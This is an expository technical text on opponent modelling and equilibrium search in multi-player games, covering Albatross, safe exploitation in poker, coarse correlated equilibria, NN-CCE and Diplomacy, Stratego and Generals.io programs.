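In cooperative games, an equilibrium strategy isn't safe, because the partner may be playing a different equilibrium. Suppose two partners each get 4 if both play A and 2 if both play B. If only the first partner plays A, both get 0, and if only the second does, both get 1. Both playing A and both playing B are equilibria, so two well-trained partners who have settled on different ones will keep getting 0 or 1.

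### How Albatross models an opponent

Mahlau and colleagues built Albatross to adapt to an unfamiliar player within a single game. It describes each opponent by one number, the temperature of a logit equilibrium, where 0 means random play and 10 means nearly optimal play. There are three stages:

1. **Proxy network.** At the start of each self-play game, the program draws a temperature for all players. Training then works as in fixed-depth search with a logit backup, except that the search uses this temperature and the network gets it as an extra input. The program draws temperatures near 0 and 10 more often, because networks tend to be least accurate at the edges of their input range.
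2. **Response network.** The program now draws a separate temperature for each opponent, and the opponents move according to the proxy network. At each node of the search, the proxy supplies the opponents' strategies and the program computes a softmax reply to them. The response network learns these replies.
3. **Play.** Albatross estimates each opponent's temperature from their moves so far, gives it to the response network and plays from that network's policy.

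Albatross therefore models weak players as assuming that everyone else is equally weak. In an older concept, the quantal Stackelberg equilibrium, the weak player instead responds to the strong player's actual strategy. Mahlau and colleagues point out that a weak player could know this strategy only after playing repeatedly against the strong one.

Here is how much a row player in the small game could gain if the column player's temperature were known:

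| Column player's temperature | Column player's probability of A | Equilibrium row player earns | Best reply | Best reply earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | A | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.20 | A | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.20 | B | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.20 | B | 0.21 |

### Estimating a temperature from moves

The estimate is the temperature that makes the observed moves most likely. For a given temperature τ, the log-likelihood adds up, over the observed moves,

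τ × (value of the chosen move) − ln Σ exp(τ × value of each possible move)

The function has a single peak, so the program can find it by repeatedly halving the range of temperatures.

To calculate the values, Albatross assumes that the other players follow the proxy's policy at the highest temperature. Assuming the exact Nash equilibrium wouldn't work in the small game, because both of the column player's moves have the same value against it, so every temperature would fit equally well.

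Suppose Albatross is the row player, and the column player's first five moves are B, A, B, B, A. At temperature 10, the row player plays A about 40.9% of the time. Against that, A is worth −0.226 to the column player and B is worth −0.183, so B is better by about 0.044. A softmax player with temperature τ chooses B with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.044τ)). The likelihood of the five moves is highest when this probability equals 3/5, the observed share of B, so the estimated temperature is ln(1.5) / 0.044, or about 9.3.

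If the column player had chosen B only twice, the estimate would be −9.3, which Albatross would raise to 0, the bottom of its range. With four Bs it would be about 32, which Albatross would cut to 10. One move can therefore change the estimate from random play to nearly perfect play. The response plays A about 40% of the time at an estimate of 9.3 and 99% of the time at 0.

The five moves are weak evidence for such a jump, since they are only 1.1 times as likely at temperature 9.3 as at temperature 0. The two moves are worth almost the same, so even a good player has little reason to prefer B. Reducing the estimate's standard error to 1 would take about 2,200 observed moves. In positions where one of two moves is better by 0.5, about 20 observed moves are enough for an opponent whose temperature is 2.

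Albatross can pool evidence from different positions, so a few clear decisions can outweigh many close ones. More observations reduce the error in the temperature estimate slowly. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) gives a method that estimates the players' payoffs and temperature together. With that method, halving the temperature error in random 10 × 10 matrix games took about four times as much data.

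### Results in Battlesnake

Mahlau and colleagues tested Albatross and AlphaZero in the same three Battlesnake modes as before, with equal total training time and five seeds each. The opponent was again the search program without a neural network, and they varied its strength by changing the number of search iterations per move.

Albatross scored higher than AlphaZero. Its lead was generally widest against the weakest opponents, and the two systems' scores converged as the opponents improved. In the stochastic two-snake mode, however, the gap was widest against opponents using about 1,000 iterations. Mahlau and colleagues suggest that these opponents surprised AlphaZero with imperfect moves that were still good enough to win some games. In Tron, a mistake usually kills the snake quickly, so AlphaZero won anyway.

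In a four-snake tournament with search programs of several strengths, Albatross also had a higher rating than AlphaZero. Albatross correctly identified AlphaZero as a strong player, estimating its temperature at 9.99.

These matches don't show how much of the gain came from estimating the temperature. Albatross's response network also trained against opponents of every strength, which could help even if its temperature input never changed. Mahlau and colleagues don't report matches between the search programs and a version of Albatross with a fixed temperature. Against its own proxy network, Albatross scored almost as well with the estimated temperature as with the true one, but the proxy plays exactly as the model assumes.

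The evaluation of Albatross also didn't include an opponent trained to exploit it. The matches show that Albatross won more against weak search programs, but they don't measure how much easier to exploit this made it.

### Results in Overcooked

Overcooked is a cooperative video game in which two cooks prepare and deliver as many soups as they can in a 400-step episode. Each delivered soup earns both players 20 points, and there are five kitchen layouts. Albatross's partner was a network trained to imitate human players.

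On average, Albatross scored 37.6% more than PECAN, the best earlier method, which trains with a varied group of partners. It beat all the baselines in four of the five layouts. The exception was Forced Coordination, where one cook has the ingredients and the other has the pots, so neither can earn anything alone. Training there with a nearly random partner produces too few rewards to learn much from.

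Albatross adapted sensibly to the estimated temperature. In one layout, where the partner stands closer to the serving counter, it left the finished soup to the partner and started the next one when the estimate was high. When the estimate was low, it fetched a dish and delivered the soup itself.

No people took part in the test, and the partner is only a rough stand-in for a person. In 58% of the recorded human actions the player did nothing, perhaps because the game ran too fast for people to react, and networks trained on this data tend to stand still. Like the PECAN researchers, Mahlau and colleagues therefore removed the "stay" action from the partner's choices and made cooks move randomly if they got stuck for more than three steps.

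A second test used scripted partners whose habits, such as putting dishes everywhere, don't fit the logit model. Albatross had the highest average score in five of the six combinations of layout and script. Its lead over the best rival, a method trained with biased partners, was clear in only two of those five (143.9 against 121.2, and 119.6 against 107.5). In the other three, the difference was within the spread of the results.

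### What one number leaves out

The estimate took roughly 10 to 30 steps to settle in Overcooked. A Tron game lasts at most 24 steps, so much of it may be over before the estimate is reliable. Mahlau and colleagues suggest starting from a prior, such as one based on the opponent's leaderboard position.

A temperature also describes only one kind of weakness, in which worse moves are less likely. Suppose the column player in the small game always plays B. Because B is the slightly better move, Albatross's temperature estimate goes to 10. It then plays close to the equilibrium and earns about 0.18 per game, when it could earn 1 by always playing B.

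The same problem comes up with partners. In the cooperative game with payoffs of 4 and 2, a partner who always plays B may be competent and following a different convention, but looks worse than random because good players choose A in the model. If the estimated temperature can't go below 0, this partner is treated as random. The best reply is then A, which earns 2 on average against a random partner, compared with 1.5 for B. Against a partner who always plays B, A earns 0 every time. Mahlau and colleagues write that both players would settle on B, but that requires a negative minimum temperature.

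Counting the opponent's moves would reveal both patterns. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) explains that in a repeated simultaneous-move matrix game, the observed frequencies converge to the opponent's strategy if the opponent doesn't change it. But this takes many observations of the same position, and positions rarely repeat in games like Battlesnake. A program can learn a single temperature for all positions quickly enough to use it, though it describes the opponent only crudely.

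Both approaches assume the opponent's strategy depends only on the position. Mahlau and colleagues say they didn't design Albatross for opponents who adapt. An opponent could play badly on purpose until the estimate falls and then exploit the response.

### Opponent models inside the tree

A search can also use an opponent model directly. *Know your Enemy* (Weil, Czech and colleagues, 2023) does this in Pommerman, where four players move at once on a grid and try to blow each other up. The single-player search explores only the agent's own moves and takes the others' moves from a model, so it can look further ahead. The two-player search also explores the nearest opponent's moves.

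The network had learned from games between rule-based programs, and one of those programs served as the model of the other players. With 1,000 simulations per move, the single-player search won 78% of its games against three copies of that program, and the two-player search won 91%. Against a different rule-based program, the single-player search again won 78%, but the two-player search won only 66% and drew 32%. Weil and colleagues suspect that the two-player search played too defensively because it assumed its opponents were stronger than they were. It also lets the nearest opponent choose after seeing the player's move, which makes that opponent stronger than a real one.

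Further training against the rule-based program raised the single-player search's win rate from about 80% to 90%, but the agents learned mostly to stand still and wait for their opponents to make mistakes. Weil and colleagues expect this strategy to fail against better players.

Even in chess, more search can hurt if the search assumes the opponent is stronger than they are. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, studied games in which the stronger side starts without its queen and needs the opponent to make mistakes. Ordinary AlphaZero-style search won 35% of these games when it searched 800 positions per move but only 25% with 20,000, because the deeper search found the opponent's best defences.

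Joshi's version stops improving the opponent's play after a set number of visits to a position. From then on, it draws the opponent's moves in proportion to the visit counts at that point, while continuing to search its own moves as usual. It won 58% with 800 positions and 82% with 20,000.

*Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System* (2025) describes a search that keeps a belief over several types of opponent. The search samples strategies from this belief, averages them and draws the opponent's move from the average. It could represent the player who always plays B if that player is one of the types.

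### Exploiting without becoming exploitable

Suppose the row player in the small game believes that the column player plays A 60% of the time. If the row player chooses A with probability x, between 0.4 and 1, the payoffs are

- x − 0.2 if the belief is right
- 1 − 2x if the column player always plays B, the worst case

At x = 0.4, the expected profit is 0.2 both if the belief about the opponent is right and in the worst case. Moving to x = 1 raises the first to 0.8 and lowers the second to −1. Every 0.1 of extra profit therefore lowers the worst case by 0.2, and the bet is worth making only if the belief is right with a probability above two thirds.

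A player can limit the damage by setting a floor on its worst-case payoff. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) requires every strategy a player uses, including those used only to gather information, to have a worst-case payoff no more than a fixed budget below that of a reference strategy. With a budget of 0.1, the row player can raise x to 0.45, which earns 0.25 if the belief is right.

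*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) introduced another method, the restricted Nash response, for poker. The player solves a modified game in which the opponent follows the model with probability w and otherwise plays as well as possible. With w = 0 the result is an equilibrium strategy, and with w = 1 it is a best response to the model.

For any w above 0, no strategy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model. The free part of the opponent already plays a best response to the player's strategy, so a strategy that was no more exploitable would do at least as well against that part. If it also earned more against the model, it would score higher in the modified game, which is impossible because the player's strategy is already a best response there.

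Johanson and colleagues tested the method in two-player limit Texas hold'em against seven programs and a near-equilibrium one. The table gives winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand, for strategies built to beat a weak program named A60. (A player who always folds loses 750.)

| Strategy | Against A60 | Against A80, another weak program | Average over all eight opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
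| Approximate best response to A60 | 2,170 | −701 | −142 |
| Restricted Nash response to A60 | 582 | −22 | 78 |
| Near-equilibrium | 93 | 41 | 56 |

The best response won by far the most from its target but lost heavily to other opponents. The restricted response kept about a quarter of that profit. Only four of the seven restricted responses averaged above 56, so a restricted response didn't always beat equilibrium play across the whole field.

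The program in Li and Huang's *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) deviates from equilibrium only after it has statistical evidence of a weakness in its opponent. Before using a new strategy, it computes the strategy's exploitability, which is how much a perfect opponent could win from it, and discards the strategy if this exceeds a limit. In Leduc hold'em, a small poker game, with a limit of 0.15 chips per hand, the program won 0.209 chips per hand more than equilibrium play, averaged over 24 weak opponents. Playing a full best response to the same opponent model half the time won 0.227, but its exploitability reached 2.04.

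One opponent played badly at first and then switched to a best response. It won only 0.009 chips per hand from the program, compared with 1.25 without the budget.

Caution also makes a program miss chances to exploit its opponents. Against 12 opponents whose errors were small and spread over many decisions, the program found enough evidence to exploit one of them after 800 hands and seven after 5,000. A program that has to judge its opponent within 24 steps of Tron could confirm only very obvious weaknesses.

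A player can sometimes exploit an opponent without risk. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) describes work by Ganzfried and Sandholm that builds on "gifts", opponent mistakes that benefit the player even when the player sticks to the equilibrium. The player can then risk what the gifts have gained. The small game has no gifts, but Battlesnake should have many, since a snake that runs into a wall loses to almost any strategy. For repeated zero-sum games, the method in *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) goes further by allowing a small expected loss in order to exploit weak strategies.

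Li and Huang's check requires an exact best response, which takes about 3 milliseconds to compute in Leduc hold'em but is infeasible in most games that need a neural network. Searches that look only a few moves ahead can use less strict methods. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) mixes an equilibrium strategy with a response to a model of the opponent, which takes about twice as long as computing the response alone. Li and Huang's result for the half-and-half mixture shows how exploitable such a mixture can be.

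*Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) uses the restricted Nash response in depth-limited search. In *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) define safety to account for the fact that strategies computed in practice are already somewhat exploitable. This definition suits AlphaZero-type systems, whose networks never reach an exact equilibrium.

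Albatross has no such limit on its losses. If it estimates a temperature of 0 in the small game, it plays A 99% of the time and loses about 0.99 per game to a column player who always plays B. A fixed-depth search could limit losses by solving each matrix game against an opponent who follows the proxy network with probability w and plays freely otherwise. No one seems to have tried this with a simultaneous-move AlphaZero.

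## What happens with more players and more moves?

If n players have m moves each, one step of the game has mⁿ joint moves, and a search that expands all of them to depth D ends in m^(n × D) positions. With three moves each, two players have 9 joint moves, four have 81 and seven have 2,187. Because the number of players and the depth multiply in the exponent, searching one step ahead with six players leads to 729 positions, the same number as searching three steps ahead with two. Giving each player more moves also increases the number of joint moves. If four people played 13-card Goofspiel, the first round would have 28,561 joint bids.

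Mahlau and colleagues therefore searched to depth 3 with two snakes but only to depth 1 with four. Depth 2 with four snakes would take 6,561 network evaluations per move, about eight times as many as AlphaZero uses.

A depth-1 search gives the network much less to learn from. It solves one matrix game whose entries are the network's own estimates for the next positions, so no real result enters the training target unless a snake dies on the next move. Sampling doesn't solve this, since 50 simulations can't try all 81 joint moves at the root even once. Mahlau and colleagues warn that tree search improves the network only weakly when it can evaluate just a fraction of the positions.

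Decoupled UCT keeps no table of joint moves, so with four snakes it needs statistics for only 12 moves per node. That may be why it came close to the logit backup in that setting.

### What an equilibrium no longer guarantees

In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium has the same value, and the players don't have to agree on one. If each plays their part of a different equilibrium, the result is still an equilibrium. Neither property holds in general for other games. The two partners in the previous section had one equilibrium worth 4 to each and another worth 2, and got 0 or 1 if they aimed for different ones.

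Being zero-sum doesn't help when a game has three or more players. Any two-player game becomes zero-sum if you add a third player who has only one move and whose payoff is the negative of the other two players' total. The first two players still have the same problems.

A standard example is the Lemonade Stand game, in which players choose places on a ring at the same time and want to be far from each other. With three players on a clock face, any evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, such as 12, 4 and 8 o'clock. Suppose one player picks 12 from that equilibrium, another picks 1 from 1, 5 and 9, and the third picks 11 from 11, 3 and 7. Each has played their part of an exact equilibrium, yet the player at 12 has a competitor an hour away on either side. Facebook AI used this game to explain why a six-player poker program can't rely on an equilibrium to protect it from losing.

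### Coarse correlated equilibrium

Regret-based methods still converge in these games, but to a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is weaker than a Nash equilibrium. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over joint moves. If a mediator drew a joint move from it and privately told each player their part, no player would do better on average by ignoring the mediator and committing in advance to one fixed move while the others followed their instructions. The players' moves can be linked, unlike in a Nash equilibrium, where each player randomises separately.

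If the mediator picks a past round at random and uses its joint move, a player's average regret is exactly what they would have gained on average by committing to the best fixed move instead. So if every player's average regret is at most ε, nobody can gain more than ε by ignoring the mediator. This holds for any number of players and any payoffs.

But the players have no mediator when the real game starts. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) gives an example based on rock-paper-scissors. The winner gets 1 and the loser loses 1, but both players lose 6 in a tie. If the mediator picks scissors against paper half the time and paper against scissors the other half, both players average 0. A player who commits to rock while the other follows the mediator also averages 0, and committing to paper or scissors does much worse, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

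If each player instead tosses their own coin to choose between scissors and paper, they tie half the time and average −3. In the game's only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each move a third of the time and average −2.

A coarse correlated equilibrium can also consist entirely of bad moves. Suppose each player in this game also has a clumsy copy of every move, which works the same way but lowers its player's payoff by 0.1. If the mediator chooses evenly among the six pairs of clumsy moves that don't tie, both players average −0.1. A player who commits to any normal move instead averages −2, because it ties a third of the time. So following the mediator is better than any fixed move, even though every clumsy move is worse than its normal copy whatever the opponent does. *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (2012) concludes that convergence to this set of equilibria is often of very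 little use for predicting what players will actually do.

*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) contains a stronger result. In some well-studied kinds of game, there are no-regret algorithms that converge as fast as possible while every player makes a strictly dominated move in every round, meaning a move that is worse than some other option whatever the opponents do. The proof uses algorithms chosen to behave badly, and common ones can do better. With regret matching, for instance, the regret for a clumsy move falls a further 0.1 behind the regret for its normal copy in every iteration. The regrets grow only like the square root of the number of iterations, so the clumsy move's regret eventually turns negative and the player stops choosing it.

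### NN-CCE

Yu and colleagues built NN-CCE, the system with a separate policy network for each player, around this kind of equilibrium. With five players and ten moves each, a single policy over joint moves would need 100,000 outputs, while five separate policies need 50 in total.

At each position, all the players run EXP-IX, a variant of Exp3. Each player keeps a weight for every move and draws a move in proportion to the weights. A value network supplies each player's loss for the resulting joint move, and the player multiplies the weight of the chosen move by

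exp(−η × loss / (p + γ))

where p is the probability of the chosen move, η is the step size and γ is a small constant. Exp3 divides by p alone and mixes in some random moves to keep p from getting too small. EXP-IX does without the random moves because γ limits the correction. With γ = 0.05, a loss of 0.6 on a move with probability 0.001 counts as about 12 instead of 600. This underestimates losses on average, but the estimates are far less noisy.

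NN-CCE works backwards through the game and uses separate value networks for each time step. A ten-step game with four players can therefore need 40 value networks, one per player per time step, though one per time step is enough if the game is fully competitive or fully cooperative. The growth in joint moves also remains a problem to some extent, because in the published settings each value network has one input for every joint move.

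Separate policies also lose the link between the players' moves. The search may find a coarse correlated equilibrium, but each policy network learns only its own player's part. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that separate policies can't coordinate this way, which can make a team exploitable. In the game with costly ties, losing the link lowers the payoff from 0 to −3.

These are NN-CCE's win rates in head-to-head play:

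| Game | Opponent | NN-CCE's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, six cards | JPSRO | 62% |
| Goofspiel, six cards | PSRO | 70% |
| Goofspiel, six cards | Counterfactual regret minimisation | 91% |
| Laser Tag | JPSRO | 74% |
| Google Research Football, three scenarios | MADDPG | 60–63% |
| Google Research Football, three scenarios | Simultaneous-move MCTS | 99–100% |
| StarCraft, three scenarios | MADDPG | 60–64% |
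| StarCraft, three scenarios | Simultaneous-move MCTS | 100% |

PSRO repeatedly trains a new policy to beat a mixture of its earlier ones, and JPSRO is a variant. MADDPG does not use search, and its agents learn with access to one another's policies or estimates of them.

The Goofspiel result against counterfactual regret minimisation looks suspicious. Six-card Goofspiel is small enough to solve exactly, and the game is symmetric, so a player close to equilibrium when only wins and losses count should at least break even against anyone. The baseline wins only 9% of its games, which is far from breaking even.

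Yu and colleagues also compared NN-CCE's success rates in football with those of MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams. NN-CCE did better in four of six scenarios and slightly worse in the other two. The gap was large only in the corner-kick scenario, at 70.0% against 65.5%.

The training budgets weren't well matched. NN-CCE used at most half as many games as MADDPG, for example 5,000 against 10,000 in one small test, but it took much longer to process each game. Yu and colleagues name longer training as its main limitation but don't give the hours. NN-CCE also generates several sets of games and trains only on the one with the most varied values, and it isn't clear whether the discarded games count towards its total.

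The MAPPO numbers come from MAPPO's own paper, and MAPPO trained against a fixed opponent while NN-CCE trained against itself. The MCTS baseline was an in-house implementation that learned from visit counts, which can be a poor target in these games, and its training stopped when it no longer improved against a random player. It lost every StarCraft game to NN-CCE, but this is weak evidence about how well a good simultaneous-move search could play. The fairest summary is that NN-CCE needed fewer games than MADDPG.

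One of the smaller experiments supports the theory about bad moves. When Yu and colleagues removed dominated moves before running EXP-IX, the average score against MADDPG rose from 15.3 to 18.8.

### Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy is far too large for any of the full-width methods. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 wins. Each player secretly writes orders for all their units, and then everyone reveals their orders at once. A unit has about 26 legal orders on average, so a player with three units has about 17,600 possible moves, and seven such players have about 5 × 10²⁹ joint moves. Late in the game, a single player can have more than 10²⁰ possible moves.

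The research covers "no-press" Diplomacy, in which players can't talk. They still have to cooperate, because attacks usually need support from other units, including other players' units. A support order works only if it exactly matches the move it supports.

Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, made the search manageable by considering only plausible moves. Their program, SearchBot, starts with a network that has learned to imitate people from 46,148 online games. On each turn, SearchBot does the following:

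1. It takes the moves that the network considers most likely for each player, usually five per unit. With three units each, that makes 15 candidates per player.
2. Every player draws one candidate from their current strategy.
3. For each player, the program estimates the value of every candidate against the moves the others drew. To do this it plays on for two or three movement phases with the imitation network and then uses a value network.
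4. It updates everyone's regrets and returns to step 2.

With 15 candidates each, the seven players have about 171 million joint moves, but one pass through these steps needs only 7 × 15 = 105 estimates, because the number of estimates grows with the sum of the players' move counts instead of the product. SearchBot ran between 256 and 4,096 passes, which took 2 to 20 minutes per turn.

Regret matching guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium here, but Gray and colleagues found that the players' average strategies in the reduced game came close to a Nash equilibrium. Averaging strategies from separate runs worked about as well, so different runs didn't seem to settle on incompatible equilibria within one turn.

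SearchBot scored 26.6% in 116 anonymous games on a Diplomacy website, where the average player scores 14.3%, and ranked 17th of 901 players. Two leading human players averaged 5.7% against six copies of SearchBot, compared with 22.5% against six copies of the imitation network alone. So searching a single turn helped a lot, at least when the search had good candidate moves to choose from.

### Learning Diplomacy without people

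In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA without human data. DORA trains much like AlphaZero, but replaces MCTS with a one-turn search that uses regret matching over candidate moves. One network proposes candidates and another estimates values, and both learn from the equilibrium the search finds.

A network trained from scratch may never propose a crucial move. In one Diplomacy position, only two replies by Austria kept France from having a strong game, and a random draw would find one of them about once in a million tries. DORA therefore uses a version of the double-oracle method. It changes the orders of a few neighbouring units in good candidate moves, and adds the best result to the candidates if it does better than the current equilibrium.

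In a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, DORA beat top human players, scoring 78% over 26 games after a correction for luck. It was still easy to exploit, since an opponent trained specifically against it won 90.5% of the time.

With seven players, the results were strange. These are the average scores of one program playing against six copies of another, where equal strength would give 14.3%:

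| One copy of | Against six copies of | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a separate training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the separate run | The first DORA | 3.2% |
| Self-play starting from human data | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play starting from human data | DORA | 3.2% |

The lone program scored below an equal share in every pairing except when self-play starting from human data faced SearchBot. Even when two versions of DORA differed only in their random starting point, a lone copy of either did badly among copies of the other. This is probably because each run learned its own conventions about who supports whom and where to attack, which a lone outsider can't match. The program in the last two rows did very well against SearchBot because both had learned from people.

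People bring their own conventions, so a program has to learn which equilibrium they play. More self-play can't supply this, because many equilibria are consistent with the rules. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, kept the search close to human play throughout training. In their program, Diplodocus, a player in the search chooses each move with probability proportional to

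exp((Q + λ ln h) / (κ + λ))

where Q is the move's average payoff so far, h is the probability that the imitation network gives it, λ sets the pull towards human play, and κ shrinks towards 0 as the search continues.

Suppose one move has a value of 0.30 and people choose it 10% of the time, while another has a value of 0.25 and people choose it 90% of the time. With κ near 0, a player chooses the better move only about 15% of the time if λ = 0.1, but about 94% of the time if λ = 0.01. During the search, Diplodocus draws a different λ for each player in every iteration, so it plans for a mix of strong and more conventional players. It then picks its own move with a low λ, since the other players don't know how strong it is.

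Bakhtin and colleagues entered two versions of Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 human players, with one program and six people in each game. Among the 43 participants with at least five games, the two versions ranked first and third, with average scores of 27% and 26%. DORA ranked 32nd with 13%. The standard errors were about 4 points, so the tournament doesn't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much harder to explain by chance. In a larger test against a mixed group of other programs, Diplodocus scored 28–29% and DORA scored 13%.

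### When hidden information lasts

Diplomacy players hide their orders only until everyone reveals them, but in other games information stays hidden for much longer. In Stratego, players take turns, but each starts by secretly arranging 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways. Whether to attack an unknown piece depends on what it probably is, and a player has to judge that from how the opponent has played, as with hidden cards in poker.

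Earlier poker programs kept track of every hand that a player might hold. That works in Texas hold'em, which has 1,326 possible starting hands, but not in Stratego. Ataraxos, the program in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025), uses sampling instead. Its belief network generates likely arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces. For each candidate move, the program plays on from these arrangements for up to 40 moves and averages the value network's estimates. It then shifts its strategy a limited distance towards the better moves and picks its move at random using the new probabilities.

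Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss, and cost only a few thousand dollars to train. Its networks learn from self-play by ordinary reinforcement learning. Unlike AlphaZero, it uses search only when the finished program plays, not during training.

In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) used plain self-play to train a policy network to superhuman level in Generals.io, a real-time strategy game with hidden information. After seven days of training on four GPUs, the network beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.
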